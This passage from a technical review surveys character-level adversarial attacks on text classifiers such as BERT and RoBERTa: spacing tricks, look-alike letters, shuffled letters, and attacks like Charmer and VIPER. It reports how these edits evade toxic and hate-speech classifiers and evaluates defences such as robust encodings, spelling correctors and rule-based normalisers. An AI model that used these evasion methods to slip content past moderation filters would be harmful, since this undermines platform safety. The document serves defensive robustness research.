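| Rules in force | Word recogniser | Robust encodings |
|---|---|---|
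| All five | 70.34 | 0.96 |
| All but the short-word rule | 74.61 | 0.96 |
| All but the one-edit-per-word rule | 74.09 | 5.46 |
| All but the last-character rule | 93.91 | 71.72 |
| All but the first-character rule | 98.58 | 88.93 |
| All but the lower-case-letters rule | 99.22 | 98.09 |
| None | 100 | 100 |

The classifier with robust encodings was about 83% accurate under attack when all five rules were in force, but less than 2% accurate without the lower-case-letters rule.

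Without that rule, the attacker can add and delete spaces, and both defences treat any string between two spaces as a word. Deleting a space turns "not good" into "notgood", and inserting one turns "movie" into "mov ie". The recogniser outputs one word for each string, so it can't restore "notgood" to two words or "mov ie" to one. Robust encodings encode "mov" and "ie" separately, and neither code is necessarily related to "movie".

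The attacker can also use digits and punctuation. "Mo7vie" isn't an allowed typo of any ordinary word, so it gets the code for unknown strings, and the classifier loses the word. The test doesn't separate the effect of spaces from that of these other characters, so the 98.09% can't be attributed to spaces alone.

Changing a word's first or last letter almost always changes its code, because all the words in a cluster share a first letter and a last letter. Jones and colleagues built the clusters by linking words only through typos that keep those letters. The short-word rule makes no difference to robust encodings because they already included short words in their assumed set.

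The 5.46% for two edits in one word is probably too low. "Mxqovie" is so far from any ordinary word that it gets the unknown code, so two edits can remove a word just as "mo7vie" does. But Charmer chooses its edits one at a time, and the first of the two usually leaves the code unchanged, so the search has no basis for selecting it over other edits.

With no rules limiting its edits, Charmer needed fewer edits on average to fool the classifier behind the recogniser (1.28) than to fool BERT alone (1.47).

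Abad Rocamora and colleagues conclude that the two defences give a false sense of robustness. They argue that the rules protect the meaning of every word, although a reader can lose one word and still understand the review. That is true of most reviews, but an attack with no rules can also turn "unfunny" into "funny". They checked the altered texts with an automatic measure of sentence similarity, which may not detect such a reversal, so some of the successes at 100% may be texts whose correct label had changed. Adding or removing a space seldom changes the meaning this way, although it can turn "nowhere" into "now here".

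### What the guarantee still covers

These results are all consistent with the guarantee of robust encodings. The exact accuracies Jones and colleagues computed imply that typos within their rules can flip about 3% of the SST-2 reviews their classifier gets right, and Charmer's 0.96% is below that.

Jones and colleagues' method also isn't tied to one set of edits. It requires only that a program can quickly list the codes an attacker could produce. A designer could drop the first-character rule and build new clusters, but these would merge more words. "Love" and "have" would share the typo "lave", and "have" is one letter from "hate", so connected components would give "love" and "hate" the same code. Agglomerative clusters could keep such common words apart, but then a typo could change one code into the other. The existing codes already lower clean accuracy considerably, and the new ones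 would probably lower it further.

Edits to spaces are harder to include than edits to letters, because the method counts each word's possible codes separately and an added space changes the number of words. A front end could delete every space and split the text again by a fixed rule. Added or missing spaces would then have no effect by themselves, but a single typo might move several of the splits.

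### Look-alike letters

Replacing a Latin "a" with the identical-looking Cyrillic letter is one Levenshtein edit, but a set contains that edit only if its alphabet includes the Cyrillic letter. Most sets in this research use only English letters or the characters that occur in a dataset.

Eger, Şahin and colleagues (2019), in *Text Processing Like Humans Do*, studied character replacements with a program called VIPER, which replaces each character with a fixed probability, choosing among up to 20 characters that resemble it or are variants of the same letter. A simpler version has only one substitute for each letter, which is the same letter with a mark above or below it.

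Six people tried to type out the original sentences. They got at least 93% of the characters right, even when VIPER had replaced 80% of them. With the simpler version, they restored 75% of the sentences perfectly, compared with 72.5% for unaltered sentences, where the only errors were copying mistakes.

The language-processing systems of the time did far worse, with losses of up to 82%. Part-of-speech taggers fell below 60% of their normal score when VIPER replaced 40% of the characters. The simpler version of VIPER harmed the systems about as much as the harder one, though people hardly noticed its changes.

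A toxic-comment classifier held up best on the overall score, but that score is a poor guide to how it handles determined users. When VIPER replaced 10% of the characters at random, 24.1% of toxic comments got a lower toxicity score, while only 3.2% of harmless comments got a higher one. In 55% of the successful cases, VIPER had by chance altered one of 20 offensive words on a list that Eger and colleagues drew up, so someone who disguises only those words should succeed more often.

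Eger and colleagues also tried several defences. The simplest replaces each unusual character with the standard one that looks most like it. This restored nearly all the lost performance for the simpler version of VIPER, but less for the harder version, which uses many substitutes, including some that look quite different from the original letter. Training on altered text combined with character vectors made from images did better on most tasks, though not on toxic comments.

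### Ten kinds of misspelling

In *From Hero to Zéroe*, Eger and Benz (2020) built a broader benchmark, Zéroe, with ten kinds of altered text, based mostly on what people can still read. They tested RoBERTa on deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Its accuracy was 90.4% on unaltered text, compared with about 33% for guessing. The table shows its accuracy in per cent at the highest of three levels of alteration, where they tried to alter 80% of the words. The last two columns are for models trained on altered text.

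| Kind of change | Example | Ordinary training | Trained on the other kinds | Trained on the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike characters | ā for a | 34.4 | 40.2 | – |
| Inserted symbols | h}ar}m}less | 34.7 | 61.1 | 80.8 |
| All letters shuffled | tstkaac | 38.4 | 51.7 | 77.0 |
| Vowels removed | hrmlss | 41.0 | 66.6 | 84.2 |
| Keyboard typos | attaxks | 44.2 | 61.8 | 79.8 |
| Inner letters shuffled | aacttks | 51.6 | 68.5 | – |
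| Typos from Wikipedia edits | attacs | 56.3 | 67.4 | 84.1 |
| Missing spaces | attacksare | 69.1 | 62.8 | 86.4 |
| Last letter dropped | harmles | 72.0 | 81.6 | 87.4 |
| Phonetic spelling | advorcariel | 82.8 | 85.3 | 89.2 |

The attacks in the table aren't equally severe. Dropping the last letter removes one character from a word, while the symbol and look-alike attacks can change most of the characters. The phonetic spellings look harmless partly because the program that made them often returned the original word.

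RoBERTa performed fairly well when spaces were missing. Eger and Benz attribute this to its subword tokenizer, which can split "attacksare" back into familiar pieces. A front end that treats every string between spaces as one word loses this advantage.

RoBERTa dates from 2019, and newer models handle much of this text better. Zhuo and colleagues found in 2025 that many large language models still performed well when nearly every word had its letters shuffled, even though people could hardly read the result. Both studies made random changes, so their scores are averages rather than robust accuracies.

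### Correctors on unfamiliar misspellings

Spelling correctors also struggle with edits they weren't built for. *BERT-Defense* (Keller, Mackensen and Eger, 2021) applied the Zéroe edits, with stronger phonetic ones, to 400 sentences and measured how often each of three correctors restored the exact original: the recogniser of Pruthi and colleagues, the dictionary tool pyspellchecker and the paper's own new method.

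For most kinds of change, the two older correctors restored 15 to 35 percentage points fewer sentences than the new method. The recogniser did about as well as the new method only on shuffled inner letters, whose order it is designed to ignore. Missing spaces hurt both older correctors far more than the new method. For example, given "Two large dogs runningin some grass", the recogniser left "runningin" unchanged.

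BERT-Defense also splits the text at spaces first, but it allows for several words in one string. It then works in three steps:

1. Compare every part of each string with BERT's vocabulary by edit distance. This gives several ways of splitting the string, and a list of likely words for each part.
2. Hide one word at a time and have BERT predict it from the others. Multiply these probabilities by those from the first step, and go through the sentence twice.
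3. Use the language model GPT to choose among the resulting sentences.

The method needed no training on misspellings and did slightly worse than 27 crowd workers on the same task. A second version matched the workers, but Keller and colleagues had adapted it to the test by giving certain edits less weight. In "h}ar}m}less", for example, deleting each repeated symbol counts as $0.75^2\approx0.56$ edits instead of 1, so removing all three counts as 1.69. This version again depends on knowing which changes to expect.

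When BERT-Defense fails, it tends to produce a fluent sentence with a different meaning. It turned "To lorge doog's wronsing in sum grass" into "two large dogs rolling in the grass", when the correct verb was "running". This error would hardly affect a topic classifier, but it might affect a task that depends on exact details. Since Keller and colleagues measured only restoration, it isn't clear how many of these errors would change a classifier's answer.

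### Text normalisation at Meta

Social media companies have to deal with many of these tricks at once, without using much computing power. *Adversarial Text Normalization* (Bitton, Pavlova and Evtimov, 2022) describes a normaliser from Meta that uses fixed rules and no machine learning. It removes invisible characters, uses a table to replace unusual characters with keyboard ones, and strips punctuation from inside words that contain enough of it. A list of offensive words lets it undo censored spellings such as "k!ll". It processes about 77 texts a second on an ordinary server processor.

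The normaliser was tested on five hate-speech classifiers that had already trained on examples people wrote to fool them. On unaltered text, their average score out of 100 was 74.1 without the normaliser and 74.2 with it.

| Change | Without normaliser | With normaliser |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters | 46.5 | 74.3 |
| Decorative fonts | 49.9 | 73.6 |
| Look-alikes from other alphabets | 55.5 | 73.5 |
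| Inserted punctuation | 48.5 | 57.9 |
| Inserted spaces | 48.3 | 51.7 |
| Keyboard look-alikes ("tex7") | 53.9 | 54.2 |
| Typos | 59.6 | 59.6 |
| Words split in two | 57.2 | 57.5 |

The rules undid the first three changes almost completely and did nothing for the last three, which they don't cover. Inserted spaces were again hard to undo.

Bitton and colleagues also asked security specialists to write hateful texts that would get past the classifiers, and let them read the normaliser's code for half of the session. Normalisation raised the average score on the 98 texts they wrote only from 39.5 to 41.3, largely because many of the texts used typos and keyboard look-alikes. This gain of under two points doesn't support the paper's claim that the protection is sufficient even against such attackers.

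*Data-Driven Mitigation of Adversarial Text Perturbation*, a study at Facebook by Bhalerao, Al-Rubaie and colleagues, compared rules of this kind with training on altered text. The researchers collected ten kinds of change from earlier research and from posts that had evaded detection. Their classifiers look for posts that beg for likes and shares. They measured AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random such post above a random other post, so 0.5 is chance.

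When nearly every word contained one of the ten changes, the AUC of one classifier fell from 0.790 to 0.635. A classifier trained on altered posts reached 0.649, and one with two clean-up rules reached 0.751. The rules target five of the ten changes, so this test is close to the best case for them.

Bhalerao and colleagues designed word vectors to handle the remaining changes, including random spaces inside words. The vectors worked well for keyboard typos and swaps. But when spaces split a dictionary word, the average of the pieces' vectors was about as far from the original word's vector as a random word's vector was.

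### Protection against one kind of edit rarely covers another

Zéroe measured how much training on some kinds of change helps with others. On the sentence-pair task, training on the kind used in the test recovered 20 points on average, compared with 10 for training on all the other kinds and 3 for training on a single other kind.

Training on one kind of edit helps most against similar edits. Training on keyboard typos raised accuracy on the Wikipedia typos from 56.3% to 69.5%, but on look-alike characters only from 34.4% to 36.0%. Training on one kind of edit can also lower accuracy on another. For example, training on fully shuffled words lowered accuracy on text with missing spaces from 69.1% to 50.9%.

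In November 2026, Khan and Akhil P found the same limit in a newer classifier. Training it on several kinds of altered text reduced its losses from unseen kinds of character change by only 3 points, from about 35%. Clean-up rules they wrote from the full list of changes cut such losses to 1.5%, compared with 23.7% for rules based on only part of the list.

### Choosing the set

Some edits cost almost nothing to include. Ordinary English text hardly ever contains invisible characters or Cyrillic letters inside Latin words, so a program can undo these edits without confusing two texts that people might really write. Such a program also extends any guarantee the classifier already has. Let $n$ be the normaliser and suppose the classifier $f$ gives the right answer $y$ on all of $B(x)$. If $B'(x)$ is a larger set whose members the normaliser always brings back into the smaller one, then

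$$n(\tilde x)\in B(x)\ \text{ for all }\tilde x\in B'(x)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad f(n(\tilde x))=y\ \text{ for all }\tilde x\in B'(x).$$

If a text has one typo in each word and any number of invisible characters, removing the invisible characters leaves only the typos, which robust encodings cover.

Changing a letter or a space can turn one ordinary text into another. No rule can determine whether "bust" is a typo for "best", or whether the writer of "nowhere" meant "now here". If the designer leaves such edits out of the assumed set, the classifier can be accurate and provably robust to the edits in the set, but an attacker may use the ones left out. If the designer includes them, the classifier has to give both texts the same answer, even when the difference matters.

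The best defense depends on who writes the text. People who mistype often leave out a space or get the last letter wrong, whereas spammers insert Cyrillic letters and switch to another trick when that stops working. Bitton and colleagues point out that an engineer can quickly add a rule for a new trick but retraining requires new examples, so they recommend rules for changes to characters and retraining for changes to wording.

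A designer who chooses a small set of edits can still measure the risk outside it by relaxing each of the set's rules in turn and running an attack such as Charmer. The attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy for each larger set, even where no proof is available. For robust encodings, this test would have revealed the weakness to spaces, digits and punctuation before an attacker did.
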